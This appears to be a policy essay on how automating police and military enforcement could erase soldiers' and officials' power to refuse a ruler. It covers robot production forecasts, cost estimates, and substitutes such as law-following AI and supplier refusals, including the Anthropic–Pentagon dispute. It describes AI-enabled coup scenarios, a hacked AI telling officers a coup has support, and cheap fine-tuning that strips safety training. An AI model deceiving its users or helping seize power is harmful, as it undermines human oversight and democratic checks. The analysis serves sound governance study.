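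People still make the final decision in all three cases. But administrative enforcement happens in records, nobody can physically resist it, and an appeal can reverse many of its mistakes. Now that software can read a file, only law and custom keep it later in the order than attack in war. Its place in the order is therefore the most likely to change. A legislature could change it with one statute, or overworked officials could change it without one by approving whatever the model recommends.

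### Plans and forecasts

Armies and legislators have set some deadlines, but hardly anyone has said when machines will pass judgment or make arrests. The closest substitutes are forecasts about the necessary abilities. For judgment, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's forecast for when AI will outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. For physical work, The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports a Bank of America estimate that makers will ship 90,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030.

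| Function | Human role left in 2026 | Main constraint | Dated plan or forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surveillance | Choosing whom to watch, checking matches, acting on them | False alarms when police search a whole population | No date, though Weber expects the human role in Chinese city systems to shrink |
| Exclusion from accounts | Appeals and difficult cases | Errors and rights of appeal | Meta planned to pass 90% of review requests for some content to language models by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder |
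| Rule-bound sanctions | Approving photographs, hearing objections | Laws that require a review or a signature | EU duty of human oversight for high-risk benefit systems from 2 December 2027, according to Digital Watch |
| Attack in war | Choosing targets or areas, launching, supplying and repairing | Jamming, reliability, trained crews | First capability of the American Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent |
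| Discretionary judgment | The final decision in most cases | Law and public acceptance | AI better than most professionals at non-physical work by 2050, the median in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey |
| Arrest and crowd control | Nearly everything except watching | Dexterity, reliability and safety | 1.2 million humanoids shipped in 2030, from Bank of America's forecast in The Straits Times |

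The robot forecast says how many machines makers will sell and nothing about whether any of them could handcuff someone.

### The fast schedule

The fast schedule begins with AI that does AI research. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a roughly 60% chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Both companies sell AI, which gives them reason to be optimistic about its progress.

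In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the total done by people. Once the two are about equal, they expect research to speed up enough to fit a century of technical progress into a decade. They compare today's general-purpose robots to a very drunk person, but they attribute the clumsiness to algorithms and scale, which large numbers of AI researchers would work on. Robots could then build factories that build more robots, and industrial output might double every few years or even every few months. A dictator could use such robots as an unwavering army and police force.

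Their decade starts soon after AI matches human researchers, not in 2025. Physical experiments could slow it down, because a robot has to try out its grip on real objects, though the two expect good simulations to replace some of these experiments. As a rough guide to the start date, Forethought's report notes that many researchers and industry leaders think AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years, which from April 2025 means by 2030 or 2035.

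Robots would also have to become cheap. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starts from a price of $100,000 and production of perhaps 10,000 a year. Solar panels became about 20% cheaper with every doubling of production. If robots do the same, a thousandfold increase (ten doublings) would cut the price to about $10,000. He thinks converted car factories could turn out a billion robots a year within five years, but adds that it could take much longer. Even at $30,000, a robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, according to AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*.

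In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), Denain and Rivière of the research organisation Epoch AI find that precision gearboxes are the tightest limit on humanoid robot production. The world makes about three million planetary gearboxes a year and a simple humanoid needs six, so current supply allows at most 500,000 humanoids a year. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. If demand exploded at the end of 2027, they think makers could clearly reach a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. This is far below Todd's billion, but their estimate assumes that ordinary people run the factories and leaves out robots that build robots.

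On the fast schedule, governments could buy robots capable of police work in the early 2030s. The estimate depends mostly on whether AI research solves dexterity by about 2030, because robot production would be large enough by then for most police forces.

### The slow schedule

The experts' median of 2050 covers only non-physical work, so a robot that can make arrests might come later. But the Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that in February 2025 forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system, which would have to pass tests of robotics as well as conversation, by mid-2030. By July 2026 the Metaculus forecast had moved to October 2032.

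The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to The Straits Times. Many of the buyers were research institutions, or companies that wanted data to train AI models. Carmakers were testing between a few and a few dozen robots in each plant. Denain and Rivière estimate that about 16,000 humanoids were produced that year, but they also say that most current models can't do much useful work. They warn against reading much into the doubling of output every six months, because it started from such a small base.

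Industrial customers also want machines that almost never stop. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* explains that a factory with 99% reliability loses about five hours a month, and that many customers expect 99.99%. Agility, an American maker of humanoids, says it has reached that level in specific applications but not in general-purpose work. In police work, failures could injure people or let suspects escape. Police in England and Wales make roughly 130 arrests a day for every 10,000 officers. If robots made those arrests and botched one in a hundred, this would happen more than once a day.

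Specialised machines often beat humanoids. According to The Robot Report, the best humanoids sort about 1,000 parcels an hour in controlled conditions, while specialised robots sort between 1,300 and nearly 3,000. Police already prefer specialised machines, such as drones and cameras. A humanoid's advantage is that it could use the same doors, stairs and cars as people, and an arrest can require all of these.

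In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one debater expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from the first humanoid robot that can do everything a person does to 100 million or a billion of them in use. He points to Waymo, whose driverless taxis work but will need years to replace most ordinary ones. This is a good argument about the whole economy, but it is weaker for enforcement because a government would need only thousands or hundreds of thousands of robot police.

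Governments also buy slowly. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years, under a programme called Replicator, but by then it had fielded only hundreds. Ukraine has bought ground robots much faster because it is fighting for survival. Delays in peacetime procurement are therefore poor evidence of how fast a frightened government could buy.

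Speed cameras had the slowest start of all. Maurice Gatsonides, a Dutch rally driver, founded a company to sell speed-measuring equipment in 1958, but Britain installed its first permanent roadside speed camera only in 1992, after Parliament changed the rules on evidence. Paradise Valley, Arizona, began using speed cameras in 1987. Almost forty years later, only a few hundred American communities have them, and several states forbid them. Voters and legislators were the obstacle in those states, so better technology would have made little difference. A ruler who controls the legislature and the courts wouldn't face that obstacle.

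The two schedules give similar dates for surveillance, exclusion and rule-bound sanctions, where software already does most of these tasks and the remaining obstacles are legal. Their dates for arrest and crowd control are decades apart.

### An illustrative calculation: replacing a force of 10,000

This calculation estimates how many robots it would take to replace the officers on duty in a force of 10,000, and what they would cost. It assumes a robot that can do everything a patrol officer does. No such robot exists, so the result shows only whether money and production would be obstacles if one did.

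For *Demanding Times* (2011), HMIC, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, surveyed every force at three times of the week. On average, 12% of officers and community support officers were in uniform, working in public and ready for duty, with a range from 9% to 17% between forces. In a force of 10,000, that is 1,200 people at a time. Dolly's *Right People, Right Place, Right Time* (2025) estimates that an American officer may be on duty for only about 1,600 hours a year, after holidays, sickness and training, so one round-the-clock post needs 5.46 officers. At that rate, 1,200 posts need about 6,550 people, which is close to the 61% of officers whom HMIC found in visible roles. The other officers are mostly detectives, custody staff and managers, whom patrol robots wouldn't replace.

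If each robot works 16 hours a day and spends the rest charging or under repair, the force needs 1,800 of them. They cost $120 million a year, assuming Todd's price of $100,000 each, a working life of three years, and annual maintenance at a third of the price. Running the AI adds $105 million at his early estimate of $10 an hour, and electricity adds about $300,000. The total is about $225 million a year, or $21 for each hour on duty. Forethought uses Todd's slightly lower figure of $18 an hour, which assumes the robots work around the clock. If an officer costs $100,000 a year in pay and pension, the 6,550 officers cost $655 million a year, or about $62 for each hour on duty.

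Other prices change the total a great deal, but the fleet still costs less than the officers. One leading developer told The Robot Report that a humanoid costs several hundred thousand dollars. At $300,000 each, the fleet would cost about $465 million a year. Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000. At that price, and with AI at $1 an hour, the fleet would cost about $35 million a year, or a little over $3 an hour. The investment bank William Blair is more cautious and expects operating costs to fall below $10 an hour by the early 2030s.

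Current production could supply a single force. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, reports the research firm IDC's count of nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, gives a lower figure, and the Chinese total in Finance.ua's *У світі за рік продали лише 7000 людиноподібних роботів* implies fewer than 20,000 worldwide. On any of these counts, 1,800 robots are two to three weeks' output.

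Whole countries would have to wait longer. England and Wales have about 146,000 officers and would need some 26,000 robots, at least as many as the world shipped in those six months. China has roughly two million police and would need about 360,000 robots, seven times the 50,000 that Morgan Stanley expects the Chinese market to ship in 2026 (Liao 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). Those 360,000 would be about three months' output at the lowest rate that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable by the end of 2030. Other governments might have trouble buying any, because Chinese makers ship at least 95% of the world's humanoids and the Chinese government could restrict exports.

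The robots would need supervisors too. General Robots, a newsletter by a robotics practitioner, puts the cost of running a humanoid in ordinary commercial work at $26,000 a year, including $2,000 for human supervision. If each supervisor costs $200,000 a year, that pays for one per 100 robots, or 18 for the whole fleet. Milwaukee's drone squad has five officers for three machines, and at that ratio the fleet would need 3,000 supervisors. Police robots that handle people by force would probably start much closer to Milwaukee's ratio.

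The calculation leaves out emergencies. When a crowd fills the main square, a human force can cancel leave and call in thousands of off-duty officers, but the robot fleet has at most 600 machines in reserve, some broken. Fielding 8,000 robots, the number of men East Germany assembled in Leipzig in 1989, would cost $800 million at Todd's price, and most would stand idle on an ordinary day. A police chief who only wants to save money would buy the 1,800 and keep human officers for emergencies, but a ruler who no longer wants to depend on those officers would have to buy the idle robots as well.

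## When does human cooperation stop being needed, and how would anyone know?

A ruler stops needing human enforcers when no group of them could halt enforcement for long enough to bring him down. Whether such a group exists depends on how many people would have to refuse, how long the ruler would need to replace them, and how long he could last without their work. A group can bring him down if replacing its members would take longer than he could last without them.

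How long a ruler can last varies widely. Sheikh Hasina fled Bangladesh the day after her generals decided against firing on the crowds. China's leaders in 1989 could wait two weeks for fresh troops because they still controlled the rest of the country.

People can also be very hard to replace without being a blocking group. In August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike, and President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them two days later. Supervisors, military controllers and controllers who had not joined the strike kept most flights going. Training enough new controllers took years, but the government could tolerate reduced service in the meantime. Machines that keep running after a walkout similarly give a ruler extra time.

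### Ten thousand police or 240 drone staff

Suppose a ruler has 10,000 riot police in his capital and needs two-thirds of them to control a large uprising, so 3,334 refusals would stop him. He then replaces them with armed drones run by 200 operators and 40 maintenance staff. Keeping enough drones in the air takes 120 operators and 25 maintenance staff, so 81 operators or 16 maintenance staff could stop him by refusing. Suppose also that he will fall if enforcement stops for ten days. The table counts days from the refusal, and all its figures are invented.

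| Group | Refusals needed | Enforcement stops | Ruler falls | Replacements ready |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riot police | 3,334 of 10,000 | Day 0 | Day 10 | Day 14 |
| Drone operators | 81 of 200 | Day 0 | Day 10 | Day 30 |
| Maintenance staff | 16 of 40 | Day 21 | Day 31 | Day 60 |

On these figures each group can block him, and each maintenance worker's refusal counts for about 200 times as much as a police officer's. But the drones keep flying for three weeks after the maintenance staff walk out, so the walkout brings him down only if the protesters can hold the square for longer than that. If he has stored another 30 days of spare parts, enforcement would stop on day 51 and he would fall on day 61. The replacements arrive on day 60, so the maintenance staff could no longer block him.

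A small staff is also cheaper to keep loyal. A $50,000 bonus per person would cost $500 million for the police and $12 million for the drone staff. He could also hire 40 spare maintenance workers, which would raise the number of refusals needed from 16 of 40 to 56 of 80, or 70%. To get the same protection against refusals by the riot police, he would have to recruit more than 12,000 extra officers.

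A walkout is easier to plan among 16 maintenance workers than among 3,334 police officers. But if one in ten maintenance workers secretly reports to the ruler, a group of 16 has less than a one-in-five chance of containing no informer. Riot police can refuse orders without planning it, because they stand together and can see one another hesitate. Technicians on different shifts may never get that chance. Small groups therefore have the most power against a ruler who automated in a hurry and didn't hire backup staff.

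### Several thresholds

Different kinds of enforcement stop needing human cooperation at different times. A large platform could probably lose most of its moderators tomorrow and still suspend accounts, but no police force could make arrests without officers. A regime can do without human cooperation only when it can automate the essential task that is hardest to automate. A ruler who only wants to scatter crowds, and is willing to kill people to do it, would reach that point much sooner than one who wants to arrest protesters and send everyone else back to work.

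The timing also varies by country. A government that can hire foreigners, as Bahrain does, may be able to ignore a refusal by its own citizens before it automates anything. One that buys its drones abroad may still need the seller's cooperation after it has stopped needing its own soldiers. Rulers who fear their armies have the strongest reason to automate quickly. According to War Room (2024), the online journal of the US Army War College, autonomous systems give authoritarian regimes more central control over operations and make them less dependent on soldiers who might one day challenge them.

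Seizing power can take far less cooperation than holding it. Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought argue that a fraction of the forces may be enough for a coup, as a few battalions sometimes have been. In a podcast interview with Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives a rough figure. He thinks a plotter wins if 10% of a force is secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% does nothing during a constitutional crisis. An army could therefore become vulnerable while most of it is still human.

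The claim depends on what the other 90% does. Instructing military machines to stay out of constitutional crises would help whoever moves first, even though the instruction sounds safe. Human units might be less passive than Davidson assumes, because the dread of killing fellow soldiers, which holds officers back in an ordinary coup, wouldn't stop them from shooting down a drone.

Plotters might also use AI to change what soldiers expect without replacing any of them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. A few officials hack it, and it tells everyone at once that the coup already has broad military support.

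Holding power takes the cooperation of many more people than seizing it. Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with its rule and would not cooperate. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refuse, but no government today could run its ports, hospitals and tax offices that way. A plotter who seized power with drones in the next few years would probably face the same problem as Ghana's officers, unless the public gave up resisting first.

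### The argument that the loss is permanent

Most political losses can be reversed, because the people who lost something can organise to get it back. The argument that losing the enforcers' veto would be permanent is that this veto is one of the main ways to force a ruler to give things back. Once he no longer needs soldiers and police, he can ignore the people who want them reinstated. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* makes the related argument that, as AI replaces officials in democracies, nobody will be left to refuse or slow down unlawful orders, and legislatures often lack the access and expertise to notice what is happening.

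Forethought's report on coups goes further and suggests that a ruler might stay in power indefinitely, with AI systems that pursue his goals far into the future. That would remove one ordinary way dictatorships end, in which the dictator dies and his successors change the system. Spain became a democracy within three years of Francisco Franco's death in 1975, largely because the king and prime minister who followed him wanted it to. Machines that only obeyed the current ruler would not have prevented this, since they would have obeyed the new king too. A permanent regime would therefore need either machines that keep pursuing a ruler's goals after his death or a long line of successors who all want to keep the system they inherit.

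Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the future will be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control. This is a personal judgement about lasting change in general, which covers far more than enforcement.

A government might struggle to bring back human enforcers even if it wanted to. If its academy trains 2,000 police officers a year, rebuilding a force of 10,000 takes at least five years. Rival states make the decision harder. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which leaders write their defence policies into drone fleets and then find them difficult to reverse, partly because voters would see a reversal as weakness. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military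 AI Risks* (2026) adds that automated operations may become too complex for people to oversee. Officers could not simply take back control of a system they no longer understood.

### What a ruler would still need

A ruler without human enforcers would still need to replace machines as they wore out or were destroyed. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) cites an estimate by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023. Protesters would destroy far fewer. If a ruler had 5,000 drones and lost 10% of those left each month, the fleet would take more than six months to shrink by half. A drone factory's refusal to supply him would therefore have little effect during a two-week uprising, though it would matter in a long conflict.

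Power workers would have even less leverage over the drones themselves. A small drone uses a few hundred watts in flight, so keeping a thousand in the air around the clock would take roughly 400 kilowatts, which one large diesel generator can supply. Data centres that run large AI models need far more electricity and are easier to cut off.

Chip makers can refuse to sell new processors, but the ones already in the drones will work for years. Export bans are also evaded, as the Nvidia computer in the wreckage at Zaporizhzhia suggests. Suppliers of a continuing service, such as SpaceX with its satellite network, have a much stronger veto because they can cut off service the same day. A ruler who wants to be safe from suppliers would therefore look first at satellite links, cloud computing and software updates.

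Most rulers also need their citizens' work and taxes. The general strike of 1920 hurt Kapp's government even though it had plenty of armed men. Drones could force people back into a factory, but they would have trouble making engineers or doctors do their jobs well. Rulers would depend less on their citizens if machines did most of the work. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on military technology and political power, suggests that control over automated infrastructure may come to matter more than taxes on labour. It also suggests that rulers may find mass protests easy to ignore, while single hackers or saboteurs can still disrupt large systems. Some people could still obstruct a government, but a saboteur needs no public support, so successful sabotage would not be much evidence of what the public wants.

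Foreign states can sometimes remove a ruler whom his own people cannot. Vietnam's army drove the Khmer Rouge out of Phnom Penh in January 1979, after Cambodians had been unable to for almost four years. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a successful cyberattack on an automated army could give the attacker control of it as well as disable it, so automation could make a ruler more vulnerable to other states. Nuclear weapons would protect him from invasion, but perhaps not from cyberattacks. Forethought's worst case is a coup in the country that leads in AI. The new rulers might come to dominate every other state, and then no foreign state could remove them.

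Court challenges have already ended some automated schemes, including Robodebt. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a Dutch system that combined records from several agencies to pick out people for fraud checks. The government didn't appeal and stopped using it. These cases are good evidence that a government that obeys its courts can undo automation, but poor evidence about a ruler who doesn't, because judges have no troops to enforce their rulings. Ministers comply partly out of principle and partly because they expect officials and police to side with the court if they defy it. The second reason would disappear if machines that obeyed only the ruler replaced those officials and police.

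Automated enforcement can be reversed while somebody can still put pressure on the ruler and somebody can still do the work by hand. The pressure could come from voters whose choice he has to accept, from workers or suppliers he can't replace in time, or from a foreign state. Control of the machines also has to be divided, so that he can't use them against whoever applies the pressure. A government that automates its police while it still depends on taxpayers, imports and elections could probably be forced to reverse the decision years later. Automating the police after those dependencies have gone is much more dangerous.

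### Signs that the veto is disappearing

Nobody publishes a measure of how much a government depends on its enforcers. An auditor or a parliament could get a partial picture by checking six things.

| Sign | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions no person can stop | Time between the system's decision and its effect, compared with the time someone needs to notice and cancel | A cancel button that nobody has time to press hides the problem, while a flood of automatic parking fines exaggerates it |
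| Time needed to restaff | Days until newcomers could run a minimum service, from training records or an exercise | A short time may only mean that recruits are plentiful |
| Who holds keys and updates | Smallest number of people who could together start, stop or change the system | Official lists leave out hidden access |
| Permission for use at home | Laws, contracts and exercises that allow military systems in domestic policing | Governments may never use a power they hold, or may ignore a ban in an emergency |
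| Concentration of command | Share of the armed machines that one person's order can move | Separate commands may run the same software |
| Recorded refusals | Orders that staff refused or cancelled, and how many of these went ahead anyway | No refusals may mean lawful orders, frightened staff or no chance to refuse |

The first sign is easy to define too loosely. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay published by the US National Defense University, defines meaningful human involvement as the ability to understand, allow, challenge or override what a system proposes, either when it decides or through authority over its design. The difference matters for the veto, because an engineer who helped set a drone's limits last year can't refuse the order it receives tonight. By this definition, a force could keep meaningful human involvement even if nobody on duty could stop anything.

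An inspectorate could test whether people on duty can stop the system in practice by inserting wrong targets or wrong fines and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with false images of weapons in the X-ray pictures. If target approvals in Gaza took 20 seconds, as Israeli officers described, reviewers there would probably have caught very few of the wrong targets. The test would only measure whether reviewers notice mistakes, though, and those who do may still approve an unjust order when it names the right person.

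Restaffing time is the most useful figure, but only when compared with how long the machines can run unattended. In the invented example, the maintenance staff have no veto even though replacing them takes 60 days, because the drones can fly for 51 days without them and the ruler can last another ten days after that. Only the government is likely to know both figures, and it has good reasons to keep them secret from foreign enemies.

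A short list of people with access can limit a ruler's power or strengthen it. If three engineers hold the only keys to a drone fleet, any one of them may be able to stop it. But if the three are the ruler's cousins, his family controls the fleet. An auditor therefore has to ask who the key holders are, who could dismiss them and whether a copy of the keys exists. A list of authorised users would not reveal the secret loyalties that Forethought fears.

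Permission to use automated enforcement at home is usually the easiest sign to see, because laws are public, though contracts can reveal it too. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) calls the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits, including the one on domestic mass surveillance, a clear sign that the department is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The rejection may be weaker evidence of planned surveillance at home, since an army might refuse to let any supplier restrict its operations even if it had no plans to use the product against citizens. A domestic exercise, or an order for software that recognises individual people, would be stronger evidence. Suppliers often can't tell how a government uses their systems, because contracts commonly forbid them to keep any data.

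Forethought proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. An auditor could apply this standard, but would first have to decide how many systems are enough. Past coups suggest that the equivalent of a few battalions in the capital could be enough, so the limit would be far below half the army. America's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would concentrate command further, though its commander would still depend on thousands of human staff. Dividing command among several generals would help less if all their systems shared the same software weaknesses, as Forethought warns they may.

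Annett and Giordano recommend decision logs that auditors can check, and these would be the obvious place to count refusals. A ruler could also use them to identify whom to dismiss, so an outside body could publish totals by unit and keep the names confidential. What happens after each refusal matters more than the total. A unit that refuses ten orders in a year has a working veto if all ten lapse, but it can only register disagreement if another unit or a program carries them out.

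### Refused orders that go ahead anyway

Even after their cooperation is no longer needed, staff may still sit at their desks, approve every order and believe they could stop the system. As long as they approve, nobody can tell whether their approval is necessary. The clearest proof comes when they refuse an important order and the machines carry it out anyway. Replacing someone who refuses proves little by itself. China's leaders replaced General Xu Qinxian in 1989 after he refused to enforce martial law in Beijing, but they still needed other soldiers to obey. If the operators of a drone fleet walked out and a minister's aide used the fleet to clear a square of protesters that night, that would show the operators were no longer needed.

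Strikes by content moderators already provide small tests of whether enforcement can continue without human cooperation. During a strike, anyone can check whether the platform keeps removing posts at the usual rate, because platforms file their moderation decisions in a public EU database. Governments seldom face such a clear test, and a ruler has no reason to arrange one in public. A drill would show that the machines can run without their operators, but the operators would know it was a drill, so it would not show whether they would obey a real order to shoot.

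Both sides therefore have to guess, and their guesses affect the result. A ruler can claim that he no longer needs his operators, and if they believe him, they will see no point in risking prison to refuse. They would then lose their veto before the technology could replace them. A ruler can also overestimate his machines and give an order that depends on people he had stopped thinking about. The Moscow plotters of 1991 found out how much they needed Alpha only when its officers refused to attack.

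## Can anything replace the human veto?

If human enforcers lose the power to refuse, machines or their makers might refuse instead, or several people might share control so that no one could misuse the machines alone. A government could also deliberately keep people in enforcement jobs. The value of each substitute depends on who might abuse the force, such as a head of state, a general or the chief of a company that builds the machines, because some of them could remove the substitute first.

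| Substitute | Who could remove it, and how fast | Head of state | General | Company chief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines that refuse unlawful orders | Whoever can retrain the system, in days | Little protection if he controls the training | Good protection | None if his firm does the training |
| Suppliers that refuse | The government, by changing supplier in about seven months | Delay at best | Little, because the firm may not see the misuse | None |
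| Divided control | A majority of key holders, or technicians with new software | Good only while the other key holders are independent | Good | Partial, if rival firms supply the rest |
| Human posts kept by law | The legislature, usually over a year or more | The best of the four | Good | Good |

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, argues that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should serve their users loyally but refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Earlier proposals required programmers to translate statutes into code. O'Keefe and his co-authors think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read a law and reason about how it applies. They would also place legal duties directly on the agents, much as the law does with companies.

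The strongest argument for replacing the human veto with law-following software is that drones running the same software would all reject an illegal order at once, whereas soldiers hesitate to refuse when they don't know whether other units will obey.

However, the law is often least clear in a crisis. Suppose two candidates both claim to have won an election, and each orders the drones to protect parliament from the other. The drones must obey the lawful president, but no court has yet decided who that is. Their designer could make them wait for a ruling, which helps whoever already holds the government buildings, or follow the incumbent, which favors that side. If he makes them predict the ruling instead, whoever trained them effectively makes the decision.

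A ruler can also change the law first, and law-following AI would then obey orders that are lawful but wrong, which humans can refuse. East German law allowed border guards to shoot people who fled to the West, and after reunification German courts convicted some guards who had done so. A machine built to follow that law would have fired, whereas about 2,500 border guards escaped to the West themselves.

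Forethought describes how the safeguard could fail even when the law is clear. In its scenario, armed forces in a hurry train their robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. The robots then carry out some of his illegal orders.

Retraining is the quickest way to undo an AI system's refusal to follow illegal orders. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Later models may be harder to alter, but someone who has a copy of the model can keep trying. A law-following fleet would therefore restrain a general who can give it orders but can't retrain it, though not a company chief whose engineers train it or a president who can make those engineers retrain it.

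### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

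Anthropic argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

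On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it did not, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then told companies that work with the military to end all business with Anthropic.

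Supporters of the Pentagon had a serious argument that a supplier the military relies on creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, though he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. For example, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception.

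On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had exceeded the statute. She found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits. Those limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not monitor, change or switch off Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government had dropped its claim that it could.

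The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, and within a month, on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first statute concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers manipulation by "any person". According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to fear that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during operations. The dissenting judge thought the second statute also required malicious intent.

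On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

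The appeals ruling also affects law-following AI. The majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain the Pentagon, even though the company couldn't change the model afterwards. On that reasoning, a government might exclude a supplier for training its system to reject unlawful orders, though a court could still distinguish refusing a crime from refusing a lawful use. Suppliers who want the power to refuse face a similar problem. Forethought recommends terms of service that the technology enforces, because a leader acting alone can't remove them. But Anthropic won in California partly because it had no technical control over the deployed model.

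### What the refusal achieved

The Pentagon kept using AI while it replaced Anthropic. Michael said in June that about two-thirds of the move to other suppliers was complete, according to MeriTalk. In September the Pentagon expected to have moved all its classified AI work by October, about seven months after the first order (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Claude kept running during the move. Officers reportedly used it to plan attacks on the first day of the war with Iran, which began within days of the ban. Anthropic's refusal did not interrupt the military's use of AI, whereas an engineer who walks out at least stops repairing the machines.

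The refusal made the Pentagon's demands public, and the courts then examined them. It also showed other companies what refusing might cost. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. In its request for a rehearing, it argued that the appeals ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment if they refuse Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A draft defence bill would reduce that risk by banning supply-risk designations for domestic companies that decline contract terms (*Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026)).

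OpenAI agreed terms with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Its contracts allow no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the contract wording that OpenAI published at the time allowed all lawful purposes, and it excluded autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Because American policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack, this excludes much less than Anthropic's term did, although the reported list looks at least as strict as Anthropic's. The Pentagon can also change its own policy. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, told his staff that OpenAI's protections were "safety theater". Elon Musk's company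 xAI had reportedly accepted all lawful uses a few days earlier.

A supplier's refusal is a weak check on a head of state, who can choose among several firms. It could be stronger if all of them refused or if only one could do the work. It is also a weak check on a general who breaks the rules in secret, because the supplier may not know. It is no check on the supplier's own chief executive, who decides what the company refuses.

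### The objection to unelected power

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military decisions that he said belong to the president and the American people, not to "unelected tech executives". The same objection applies to law-following drones, because if they reject a president's order, the judgement comes from the people who chose their training data, who are also unelected.

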